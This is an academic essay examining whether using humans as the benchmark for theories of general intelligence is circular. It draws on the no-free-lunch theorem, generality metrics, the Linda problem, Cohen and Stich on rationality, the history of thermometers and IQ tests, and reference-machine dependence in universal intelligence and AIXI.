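The claim that humans can handle only a tiny sliver of possible questions does not show that humans in particular are specialised, because the same is true of every finite system. If a question depends on 60 yes-or-no facts, there are 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations of facts, and if the right answers follow no pattern, the only way to know them all is to store each one. A brain that could store 10¹⁵ bits would have room for about a thousandth of the answers. A data centre would run out of room at 100 facts, which have about 10³⁰ combinations. Counting questions this way also gives a patternless table of answers as much weight as the laws of motion.

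### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. There are several versions. The one in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, concerns an algorithm that learns to label things:

Suppose each item in a finite set has one of k possible labels, and every labelling of the whole set is equally likely. If an algorithm sees the labels of some items and guesses the others, the expected proportion of wrong guesses is (k − 1)/k for any algorithm.

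The expected error is 50 per cent with two labels and 90 per cent with ten, the same as for random guessing. For example, three boxes each hold a red or a black ball, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. If someone opens two boxes and finds red in both, the third ball is still equally likely to be red or black. A player who expects red does no better than one who expects black or tosses a coin. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a corresponding result for optimisation in 1997. Any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

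Lattimore and Hutter remark that people often use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against general-purpose algorithms and in favour of work on specific domains. But the theorem applies to specialists too. Averaged over all possible problems, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins does no better than a generalist or random guessing. Both specialists and generalists can beat random guessing only when some problems are more likely than others.

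The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Nearly all of them are patternless. Fewer than one binary sequence in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than itself. Universal intelligence gives patternless cases little weight, and even a modest preference for simplicity is enough to make the theorem inapplicable. In the game with the boxes, suppose all-red and all-black each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six arrangements each have a probability of 1/12. After two reds, a third red is three times as likely as a black, so a player who predicts red is right three times in four.

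Occam's razor is itself an assumption about the world, so relying on it does not escape the no free lunch theorem. Goldblum and colleagues, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), observe that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning from data that really are simple. Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how well a learner's preferences match the problems it meets. As Hassabis conceded, every learner has to favor some kinds of problem at the expense of others, but the theorem does not show that it must favor only a narrow range.

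Goldfeder and colleagues have another argument that doesn't need the theorem. If an agent divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This argument would succeed if each task had to be learned separately, but a child who learns the school method of addition can apply it to any sum. They acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can help one another, but reply that other tasks compete for the same capacity, so that learning one makes the system worse at another. Both effects occur, so how general a finite agent can be depends on how much the tasks have in common, and we can't determine that from an argument about energy.

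### Which humans, and which tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that "human-level intelligence" is only a "sociological comparison", because people differ in ability, education, culture and the tools they can use, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine the scores. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find the same vagueness in AI companies' definitions, which could refer to the best human at each task, a random human, an average one or all of humanity. The choice matters because submarines and aeroplanes are evidence of what millions of people can do over several generations, and no individual could build either from scratch.

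Majumdar adds that humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality, because their competence depends on the task. He measures an agent's generality by its average performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within a stated budget of time, memory and other resources. For example, a person might score 0.9 at conversation and 0.1 at long multiplication without paper, while a calculator scores 0 and 1 on the same tasks. If nine tasks in ten are conversations and the rest are multiplications, the person averages 0.82 and the calculator 0.1. With the proportions reversed, the person averages 0.18 and the calculator 0.9.

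Majumdar concludes that generality has no meaning apart from some distribution of tasks, so humans lack absolute generality only in the sense that every agent does. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make an agent no longer count as generally intelligent. This can happen to an agent close to any cut-off, much as a person can stop being "over six feet tall" by losing a millimetre. The agent's average score is steadier. If scores run from 0 to 1 and one task in a thousand changes, the average moves by at most 0.001.

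### Breadth without brilliance

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked out a way to measure breadth separately from ability. In *I.G.* (2018), he compares two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, and the other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. The first seems more general, but evenness alone is not enough to measure generality, because some tasks are harder than others and we should expect a general agent with limited resources to fail the hardest.

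Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore count an agent as fully general if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and at nothing beyond. Let ψ(h) be the agent's average score, from 0 to 1, on tasks of difficulty h. Then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

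generality = 1/S.

Capability is the area under the agent's curve, and spread measures how far the curve differs from a single sharp drop. Three imaginary agents facing difficulties from 0 to 10 have the same capability but very different generality.

| Where the agent succeeds | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
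| No tasks up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

On this measure, failing easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones makes someone less general. Carlsen's defeats by computers need not make him less general, since they may only show the limit of his ability. Mental arithmetic would have been a better example for Goldfeder and colleagues. Multiplying two 12-digit numbers takes a computer very few steps, yet most people can't do it in their heads. They can follow a conversation in a noisy room, which takes far more computation.

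Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. They rated the difficulty of each series by a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts computing time. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series and failed simpler ones with a different kind of pattern. On another test, however, a group of simple programs that learn by trial and error had about the same capability as a group of people and were more general. Of 496 people who attempted a set of mazes, about 13 per cent did worse on the easy ones than on the hard ones.

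Each of these results concerns breadth within one kind of test, so none shows how general people are across all tasks. The results also depend on how researchers rate difficulty. If they called a task hard whenever most people failed it, people would come out as general almost automatically, which is why the independent rating in the letter test is valuable.

The premise holds up only as the comparative claim that humans can learn a wider range of things than mice or chess programs can. That claim is enough to support the weaker requirement that a theory rank humans sensibly against other agents.

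### Whether AI systems are a second case

A second example of general intelligence would help theorists separate what is essential to it from what is peculiar to humans. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) propose large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as that example. According to Erika Johnson of their university, they sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle level includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the best models had reached the first two levels.

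Others stressed what was missing. Fortune (2026) reported Hassabis's view in January that artificial general intelligence might need one or two more breakthroughs. The Decoder later reported a similar view from Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the development of Google's Gemini models. He thought current models were strong at programming and mathematics but could not yet learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. AI systems have since made real breakthroughs in mathematics, so learning from experience is now the more significant gap. LeCun argues that AI systems don't come close to animals in understanding the physical world and planning in it. A system that can do research mathematics but lags behind a cat in these abilities is odd, though perhaps no odder than humans, who can speak but are bad at multiplication.

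Chen and colleagues claim that language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual humans do. Easwaran points out that they assume humans have it and set aside the opposite view as too remote from most discussion of AI. If LeCun is right that humans lack it, they also lose their basis for attributing it to the models. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notes that they define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, yet call requiring a body "an anthropocentric bias."

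Some critics reject the inference from behaviour altogether. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, like Block, appeals to the look-up table. He says that when a person answers well, we also know that a normal human brain produced the answer, and that this is relevant evidence. Like Block's argument, this does little to challenge a theory that is only about action. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text explains their behaviour without any need to suppose that they are intelligent. But a complete neuroscience would also explain human behaviour by a known mechanism, and nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Leon Bergen, who wrote the comment with Chen, says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

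Statistics might seem to offer a more neutral test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) took the published scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks and looked for the pattern Spearman had found in people. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent in people. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92 per cent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among four later ones, released when companies were introducing models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline.

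A strong common factor is weak evidence that any one model is general. If each new model were better than the last at both algebra and programming, and none could tie a shoelace, the scores would still show a strong common factor. Krakauer also warns that the models are not independent of one another. They learn from overlapping internet text, and companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks.

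Language models are not independent of humans, who wrote most of their training text and chose their tasks. A model might resemble a person because both are intelligent or because the model learned from human writing, so the differences between them are more informative. Language models solve olympiad problems without having had a body or a childhood, so neither is necessary for solving them, even though every human mathematician has had both. This doesn't show that a mind could have reached that point without help from creatures with bodies, since such creatures wrote the text.

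Programs that learn by playing against themselves rely much less on human examples than language models do, and some of their methods carry over from one game to another. But people invented the games, and a program that has mastered several of them still can't hold a conversation. The artificial systems with the widest range are currently language models, which are also the ones that have learned most from humans. A theory that fits both humans and language models therefore has less support than it would if the two were independent.

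## How the test becomes circular, and when a circle does no harm

If a theory and an example are bound to agree, their agreement is no evidence for the theory. Using humans as the benchmark can guarantee agreement in several ways. A theorist may define intelligence as whatever humans have, take the rules of good reasoning from human intuitions and then grade humans by them, or revise a test until it ranks people in the expected order. In each case, the thing being tested helps set the standard, which rules out some result that should be possible. The circularity is vicious if the test cannot fail at all. But every measurement needs an initial standard, and the history of the thermometer suggests that a circular start need not ruin the measurement.

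### Intelligence as whatever humans have

From 1889 to 1960, the metre was defined as the distance between two marks on a metal bar near Paris. Anyone could find that a table was longer than a metre by comparing it with the bar, but nobody could find that the marks themselves were more or less than a metre apart. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that "general intelligence" is used to mean the range of abilities humans have. Under that definition, a researcher could find that mice lack general intelligence but not that humans lack it, and nothing could have more of it than humans. A being that could learn everything people can, ten times as fast, and a great deal that they can't, would score no higher than an ordinary person.

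People can use an example to explain a word without making it part of the definition. English speakers once called whales fish, and might well have pointed to a whale when teaching the word to a child. People stopped calling whales fish after naturalists found that whales breathe air and suckle their young. If humans are an example of general intelligence in this looser way, evidence could in principle show that they don't have it. LeCun's claim that humans are not general is then open to debate rather than a contradiction in terms.

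Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, criticises a similar guarantee in an argument he cautiously attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, to describe a creature as believing and wanting things is to treat it as fully rational, so a creature that reasoned irrationally would have no beliefs. An experimenter could therefore never find a person with irrational beliefs. Stich replies that it makes perfect sense to say that someone's beliefs are inconsistent. He suggests that people ascribe beliefs to others who resemble them in relevant ways, which would explain why ordinary mistakes are easy to describe as beliefs and blatant contradictions are not.

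Stich's suggestion replaces the guarantee of rationality with a human benchmark, so a sufficiently alien mind might get everything right and still be hard to credit with beliefs. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this difficulty because it counts only actions and rewards.

### The Linda problem

The circle is harder to spot when the norms come from human intuitions. Philosophers began to argue about this case around 1980, after psychologists had reported a series of experiments in which most people broke rules of logic and probability. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known one in 1982, and *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) gives its full wording. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear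 demonstrations. The participants then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

Among people with no background in statistics, 89 per cent ranked it as more probable that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. So did 85 per cent of a group of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school. This ranking can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 5 in every 100 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and 4 of those 5 are active feminists, then the chance that Linda is a bank teller is 5 per cent and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 4 per cent. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

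According to Stich, Kahneman and Tversky explain such answers by proposing that people judge how closely a person resembles a stereotype, and average the two judgements when there are two stereotypes. If Linda's resemblance to a typical bank teller is 0.1 and her resemblance to a typical feminist is 0.9, the average is 0.5, which is far above the figure for a bank teller alone. Averaging is a sensible way to measure resemblance, but it doesn't work for probability.

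The experiment may not show a reasoning error, because someone who sees both statements in one list might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. In the example above, only 1 woman in 100 fits that description, so the majority's ranking would be correct.

Stich describes a related study that largely avoids this problem. One group estimated the chance that the person described in a profile belonged to a simple category, such as lawyers, and a separate group did the same for a compound category, such as Republican lawyers. Nobody had to compare the two, so people had little reason to read "lawyer" as "lawyer who is not a Republican". When the profile suggested a Republican but not a lawyer, the estimates for "Republican lawyer" were still significantly higher than those for "lawyer". The design's weakness is that no one gave both estimates, so no one contradicted themselves.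 But a misreading of the question is unlikely to explain the results of both studies.

Other critics accept the results but reject the standard used to judge them. *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?* (Polonioli, 2015) examines a school of psychologists who think research on bias has used the wrong question formats and, more importantly, the wrong norms. They think researchers should judge people by how well they achieve their goals rather than by logic or probability theory.

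### Cohen's argument that humans cannot fail

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted in 2008), went further and argued that no experiment could show human reasoning to be faulty at its root. He wrote before the Linda results appeared, but his argument would apply to them equally. In Stich's account it runs roughly as follows:

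1. The evidence for any rule of reasoning consists of people's intuitions about which particular inferences are good.
2. The correct rules are the simplest set that accounts for most of these intuitions.
3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason must also look for the simplest set of rules that accounts for most of these intuitions.
4. So the correct rules and the rules of human reasoning are the same, and people's errors are only slips in applying them.

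Cohen's way of finding the correct rules is a form of reflective equilibrium, in which a theorist adjusts principles and judgements to each other until they agree. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it to justify rules of inference. For example, a theorist might propose that "all A are B" implies "all B are A". This works for bachelors and unmarried men, but "all dogs are animals" plainly does not imply "all animals are dogs", so the theorist drops the rule. If a rule accounts for thousands of intuitions and conflicts with only two or three, the theorist may keep it and discard the conflicting intuitions. Cohen compares these exceptions to the small departures from the ideal gas laws that physicists tolerate.

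The distinction between an ability and slips in using it comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who called the two competence and performance. A speaker who knows English well may still lose track of a long sentence and finish it ungrammatically. A linguist who collected such slips would learn about memory and attention, but could not show that the speaker's grammar was wrong, because they count as slips only by the standard of that grammar. Cohen treats errors of reasoning the same way. He admits that people make many, but insists that their underlying competence is sound.

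Cohen accepts this consequence. If people turned out to have a different competence, he writes, it "would just generate evidence that called for a revision" of the norm. His view allows only two readings of the Linda experiment. Either most participants misapplied a rule they possess, and their competence is fine, or their answer reflects their competence, and the theory of probability needs revising. This excludes the possibility that the rule is right and human competence violates it.

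### Stich's reply

Stich attacks Cohen's argument through its comparison of reasoning with language. French and Korean speakers have very different linguistic competences, and an Oxford don and a Shetland crofter differ to a smaller degree. Cohen assumes that everyone has the same reasoning competence, but Stich finds no reason for this in Cohen's work except a brief suggestion that the competence may be innate. Whether people's reasoning competences differ is a question for research. If they differ, Cohen's method yields a different set of norms for each competence.

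Linguists can accept many grammars because nobody needs to know whether French or Korean is correct. But people want to know whether an inference is correct. Cohen could say that each person's competence is right for that person, but then any inference, however stupid, would be correct for anyone whose competence included it. He could instead treat the majority's competence as the correct one. Stich doubts that most people share a competence, and thinks that even if they do, it could easily be wrong.

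Stich's example is regression to the mean. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, and those who get eight or more heads toss ten more times. On average they will get only five heads the second time. People find this obvious with coins but tend to forget it elsewhere. If a pupil does unusually well in one exam and less well in the next, most people look for a cause, such as laziness or too much praise, although part of the first result was probably luck. Stich says that if most people ignore regression, then most people infer badly, and he does not think that being in the majority could make them right.

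Stich proposes that people judge reasoning by the reflective equilibrium of experts. Many educated people find regression to the mean counterintuitive, but sensible ones distrust their intuition once they learn that statisticians accept the principle. Psychologists who find fault with their subjects' reasoning are applying an expert standard, and Stich thinks it is no more surprising for lay people to fall short of that standard than to make mistakes in physics.

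Deferring to experts makes it possible for most people to fail, but the test is still circular if experts are defined as the people who accept the standard principles. No expert could then reject those principles, and the experts' competence would be as safe as everyone's was on Cohen's view. Experts in many fields have also agreed on things that were false, so it seems better to treat their agreement as evidence that a principle is correct than as what makes it correct. How strong that evidence is depends on how they came to agree. Statisticians, for example, can prove the conjunction rule in one line and check regression to the mean by tossing coins.

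### The best answer open to Cohen

Cohen answers the appeal to experts well by pointing out that experts are human too. They had to learn the theory of probability, and lay people who follow the proof usually come to accept it. So the expert's norm may only be what ordinary competence produces when people have time, patience and a clear statement of the problem. The Stanford graduate students' answer supports him. They must have known that a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, so their answer looks more like a slip than ignorance of the rule.

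This answer creates a problem because Cohen describes intuitions as "immediate and untutored" inclinations to judge, and following a proof is a kind of tutoring. If he allows only untutored intuitions, the majority's answer about Linda counts as data, and a statistician's objection doesn't justify removing it. If he also allows what people accept after instruction, most people's untutored reasoning could be badly wrong by the resulting standard. The claim that humans are rational would then mean that they are teachable, which is true and important but much less than he set out to prove.

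Some people are also hard to teach. In an experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, which Stich also describes, each of four cards had one half covered. Participants had to say which cards they needed to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Only 5 of 128 university students answered correctly. One common answer was to uncover only the card with a visible circle on the left. When the experimenters also uncovered a card with no circle on the right, a circle appeared on its left. Many participants agreed that this card broke the rule, yet insisted that they had not needed to see it. Cohen can say that a longer discussion would have changed their minds, but unless he limits the discussion, no amount of stubbornness could count as evidence against his view.

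Stein, in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994), also finds Cohen's argument initially appealing, but concludes that neither a general version nor the one based on reflective equilibrium shows that humans are rational. Wide reflective equilibrium, the form philosophers now usually defend, makes Cohen's identity even harder to sustain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it requires theorists to consider every plausible set of principles and all the relevant philosophical arguments for them. A psychologist describing how people reason does not have to do this, so the two theories need not be the same.

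Cohen also points out that people could not even drive cars unless they assessed uncertainties fairly accurately, and that the students who do so badly in psychology experiments go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. This argument isn't circular, because people could have turned out to be bad at driving and running institutions. Their success is good evidence of competence at those tasks, but weaker evidence about reasoning in general. Institutions also have auditors, second opinions and written records to guard against their members' mistakes.

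### How thermometers corrected the senses

The philosopher Hasok Chang has studied a circular test that turned out well. No one could check the first thermometers against an accurate one, because none existed. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, explains how people got around this problem.

Early thermometer makers started with the feeling of hot and cold, and they took some of their reference points from the body. Isaac Newton used the heat of blood in 1701, and around 1727 John Fowler used the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still.

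The next step was the thermoscope, a device in which a fluid expands as it warms. It shows which of two things is warmer but gives no numbers. People had reason to trust it because it agreed with their senses in clear cases. If the fluid had risen in snow and fallen beside a fire, they would have thrown it away.

Once the thermoscope had earned this trust, people could use it to correct their senses. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives a single reading for the lukewarm water. Because the two sensations conflict, the person does not have to take the instrument's superiority on faith. Under what Chang calls the "principle of respect", the new standard must agree sufficiently with the old one, but it does not have to agree in every case.

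Thermoscopes also allowed people to look for fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. If the fluid returns to the same mark whenever ice melts, melting ice can serve as a fixed point, and no numbers are needed to see this. Instrument makers could then call melting ice 0 and boiling water 100 and divide the distance between the two marks.

Thermometers calibrated with boiling water then helped to show that water does not always boil at the same temperature. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100°C in a metal vessel but at about 101.2°C in a glass one. Jean-André De Luc had earlier spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the purified water did not boil until it reached 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam instead, and in 1842 François Marcet confirmed that steam stayed within a few tenths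 of a degree of 100°C even when the water below it was above 105°C. But around 1880 John Aitken found that steam without dust could cool below its usual condensing point without condensing, so its steady temperature depended on the dust in ordinary air.

Thermometers filled with different liquids also disagreed between the fixed points. In a table from Chang's book, which the NYU notes reproduce, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26 when a mercury thermometer reads 50. All three agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers marked them that way, so this agreement is no evidence that any of them is right. If temperature is a single quantity, their disagreement between those points shows that at least two are wrong.

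The nineteenth-century physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied a detail that should not matter. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that at high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C, while air thermometers containing air of different densities differed by only about 0.3°C. This did not prove that air thermometers were right, since broken thermometers all stuck at 20 would agree perfectly. The test was still informative because mercury thermometers could have passed it and did not.

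Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Investigators begin with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. They never reach a standard that needs no support from the others. In a passage quoted in the NYU notes, Chang says the idea of mutually supporting beliefs shows its real potential "as a philosophy of progress, rather than justification."

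### How IQ tests kept their starting point

Intelligence testing began similarly but, according to Akbay in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* (2025), did not progress in the same way. Binet had no accurate measure of intelligence to check his test against, so he compared children's scores with other evidence, such as their teachers' assessments, and changed the test when the two disagreed. The American psychologist Henry Goddard distrusted Binet's test until its results matched his assistants' opinions of the children at a training school in New Jersey. Akbay does not object to starting this way. The teachers' opinions had the same role as the feeling of hot and cold.

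The test became circular in later revisions. Lewis Terman, who adapted it for American use, selected questions so that the average child of each age would score 100. He and Maud Merrill revised it in 1937, choosing questions that would make the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell-shaped curve. They admitted that intelligence itself might not be distributed this way and that they had to assume the answer to construct the scale, which they called "the old problem of lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps." The curve of scores was therefore not evidence of how intelligence is distributed.

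Terman and Merrill also removed questions that seemed less fair to one sex. Suppose girls are ahead by 10 percentage points on six of a test's ten questions, and boys are ahead by 10 points on the other four. Girls then lead by 2 points on average. Dropping two of the questions that girls do better on reduces the lead to zero, without anyone learning anything about girls or boys. There may be good reasons to want such a test, but nobody can then cite equal scores on it as a discovery.

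IQ scoring also removes average differences between ages. David Wechsler, who designed the best-known tests for adults, defined IQ by how far a person's score lies from the average for their age. An average person of 25 and an average person of 75 therefore both score 100, however differently they perform. This means average IQ cannot show a decline with age, even if the raw scores do.

Researchers also judged new tests by old ones. Terman and Merrill assessed their 1937 revision partly by how well it agreed with the test it replaced. If the older test overrated fast readers, a new test could seem valid because it made the same mistake. Wechsler criticised this practice and asked how school progress could validate a test that Binet had designed to improve on teachers' opinions. Akbay notes that Wechsler later used the same kinds of evidence.

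The psychologist Edwin Boring suggested in 1923 that intelligence, as the tests measure it, should mean what the tests test. On that definition, no one could find that the tests measure the wrong thing. Physicists could discover that some mercury thermometers were wrong because they did not define temperature as whatever happens to mercury in a glass tube. Akbay calls it "degenerate bootstrapping" when a field keeps refining its tests by standards that depend on those tests.

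Akbay's diagnosis of circularity is most convincing where agreement was built in, and less so where the tests were used to make predictions that could have failed. School grades are a doubtful check, because exams and intelligence tests contain similar tasks. Job performance is a better one. Akbay cites a correlation of about 0.2 between test scores and job performance, so scores account for about 4 per cent of the variation in performance. That is weak but real evidence that the tests measure something useful outside school, though it doesn't show that they measure intelligence.

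Brain research might provide a more independent check. An early scanning study by Richard Haier found less brain activity in people who scored higher on a reasoning test. Later work found more activity in men who were better at mathematics, and no such relation in women. If researchers treat IQ as the true measure of intelligence and keep only the brain measurements that match it, the check is still circular. Akbay thinks such research can make progress to the extent that its findings lead people to change their idea of intelligence, and not just to find brain measurements that match the old scores.

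### A criterion for harmless circles

The feeling of warmth and the teachers' opinions were both imperfect, and both influenced the instruments that came after them. They differed in what happened when the evidence disagreed with them. The history of thermometers suggests that a circle is harmless if independent evidence can correct the starting standard. Evidence is independent in this sense if nobody designed it to agree with the standard and it could have shown the standard to be wrong.

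By this criterion, a theory of intelligence can start from humans. We would reject a theory that ranked people below bacteria, just as we would reject a thermoscope whose reading fell beside a fire. But anyone who starts there must be willing to let later evidence overrule some human judgements, and needs to know where such evidence might come from.

Gambling is one source. Suppose one ticket pays £10 if Linda is a bank teller, and another pays £10 if she is a bank teller and an active feminist. If someone buys a ticket of the first kind for each of the 100 women in the earlier example, the tickets pay £50 in total, while tickets of the second kind pay £40. The first kind pays every time the second does. The terms also define "bank teller", so a buyer who prefers the second kind can't say the wording was ambiguous.

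Cohen might reply that human judgement still settles the matter, because someone has to count the money and decide that £50 is better than £40. In a way it does, but this correction comes from a different human ability, since counting banknotes makes no use of anyone's intuition about what Linda is like. Similarly, physicists read a thermometer with their eyes, and what they see does not depend on whether their hands feel warm.

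Whether people achieve their goals is a broader check. Polonioli agrees with the psychologists who want to judge people this way, but argues that people often fail by this standard too. They can fail even though the standard is based on their own goals, because wanting something does not guarantee getting it. Legg and Hutter's measure also comes from humans, since it began with definitions of human intelligence, but it does not guarantee that humans score well.

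Supporters of universal intelligence have to meet the criterion too. If people's habit of continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 were the only reason for building Occam's razor into the theory, nobody could count that habit as evidence that humans satisfy the theory. Occam's razor would need independent support, such as a record of simpler hypotheses making better predictions.

Using human intelligence to test a theory is circular if every difference between what people do and what the theory recommends is counted against the theory. No evidence could then show that people reason badly, just as no evidence could show that the metre bar was the wrong length when it defined the metre. Treating every difference as a human error would also be circular.

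People who use the human case to adjust a measure of intelligence can avoid circularity by adjusting it with some comparisons and testing it on others. If they choose the tasks so that humans outrank mice and mice outrank bacteria, those rankings no longer support the measure. But if the measure then correctly predicts which of two unfamiliar animals will learn a new maze faster, that result does support it, because the prediction could have been wrong.

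## Choosing the reference machine so that humans come out intelligent

The theory of universal intelligence does not specify a reference machine. Nobody can rank two agents without choosing one, because the machine determines how many bits it takes to describe each environment. Someone who was sure that humans are the most intelligent animals could try one machine after another until humans ranked first.

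A small change in the reference machine can change a ranking. In the earlier example of the specialist and the generalist, environments A, B and C had descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Suppose another machine also describes A in 1 bit, but needs 3 bits for B and 4 for C. The specialist still earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in each of B and C, and the generalist still earns 0.6 in all three.

| Machine | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
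|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.4875 | 0.525 |
| New | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.46875 | 0.4125 |

One extra bit for B and C puts the specialist ahead.

### The invariance theorem

The usual defence is a result called the invariance theorem:

For any two universal machines U and U′, there is a number c such that, for every x, the complexities of x on U and U′ differ by at most c bits.

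It holds because switching machines adds at most the length of a translating program, and Legg and Hutter point out that this length is the same for every x. Each direction has its own translator, and c is the length of the longer one.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to two programming languages, LISP and Python, and grants that the constant may be large but calls it irrelevant for long enough strings. That is fair for file compression, since 1,000 bits hardly matter in a file of a billion. But universal intelligence uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of c bits multiplies an environment's weight by up to 2^c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a limit of 4^c if the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. For c = 10, 4^c is about a million, and a translator between real programming languages would be much longer than 10 bits.

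The constant also doesn't become negligible as the environments get longer. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, pointed out that a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of any agent's score. The rest have such long descriptions that they carry almost no weight. The score therefore depends mostly on environments with short descriptions, where a few bits matter most.

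The theorem also depends on whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the complexities per symbol converge, but if we start with a particular sequence and then pick the machines, the difference "can be literally anything". Anyone looking for a machine that favours humans is picking the machine second, because humans already exist.

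### Rigged machines

Hibbard showed how to build a universal machine that gives a weight of 1/2 to any chosen environment and almost nothing to the rest. Given the program "1", the machine runs the chosen environment. If a program starts with between one and ten 0s and then a 1, the machine never finishes. If it starts with eleven 0s, the machine skips them and runs whatever follows as an ordinary machine would. The machine is universal because it can still run anything, but every other environment needs a program at least 11 bits longer, and the combined weight of those environments is less than a thousandth.

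If the chosen environment is chess and Deep Blue's expected reward there is 0.9, Deep Blue scores at least 0.45. The simple table-keeping agent that Legg and Hutter ranked above it would score close to zero, because it would hardly ever win. If the chosen environment were a dinner party instead, humans would score far higher than both.

Leike and Hutter (2015) went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showing that the wrong reference machine can ruin AIXI itself. They take any computable policy, even a bad one such as always guessing "two" in the coin game, and describe a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but never rewards it again once it does anything else. Some reference machines give this world, for example, a hundred times the weight of all the normal possibilities.

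An AIXI that uses such a machine expects a reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.01, from disobeying, because only the normal possibilities would reward disobedience. If a dollar counts as a reward of 1, always guessing "two" with fair coins earns an average of 0.25. So AIXI keeps guessing "two", although "one" would earn twice as much, and will disobey only if it comes to expect almost nothing from obeying.

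More experience doesn't correct this, because an obedient agent sees the same things in both worlds and never finds out what would have happened if it had disobeyed. Solomonoff's method of prediction is safer in this respect. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes "gruesome" machines, on which a row of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a row of zeros alone. A predictor with a gruesome machine may wrongly expect a one, but it sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so it can correct itself.

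Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. They also show how to choose a measure on which a given AIXI scores badly. If its first action is 0, they put nearly all the weight on a world where 0 leads to hell and any other action leads to heaven. That AIXI then scores almost 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1.

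Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some reference machine. So if a person's behaviour over a lifetime follows a computable policy, that person is nearly optimal on some machine. Because such a machine is guaranteed to exist, finding one is not evidence that humans are intelligent.

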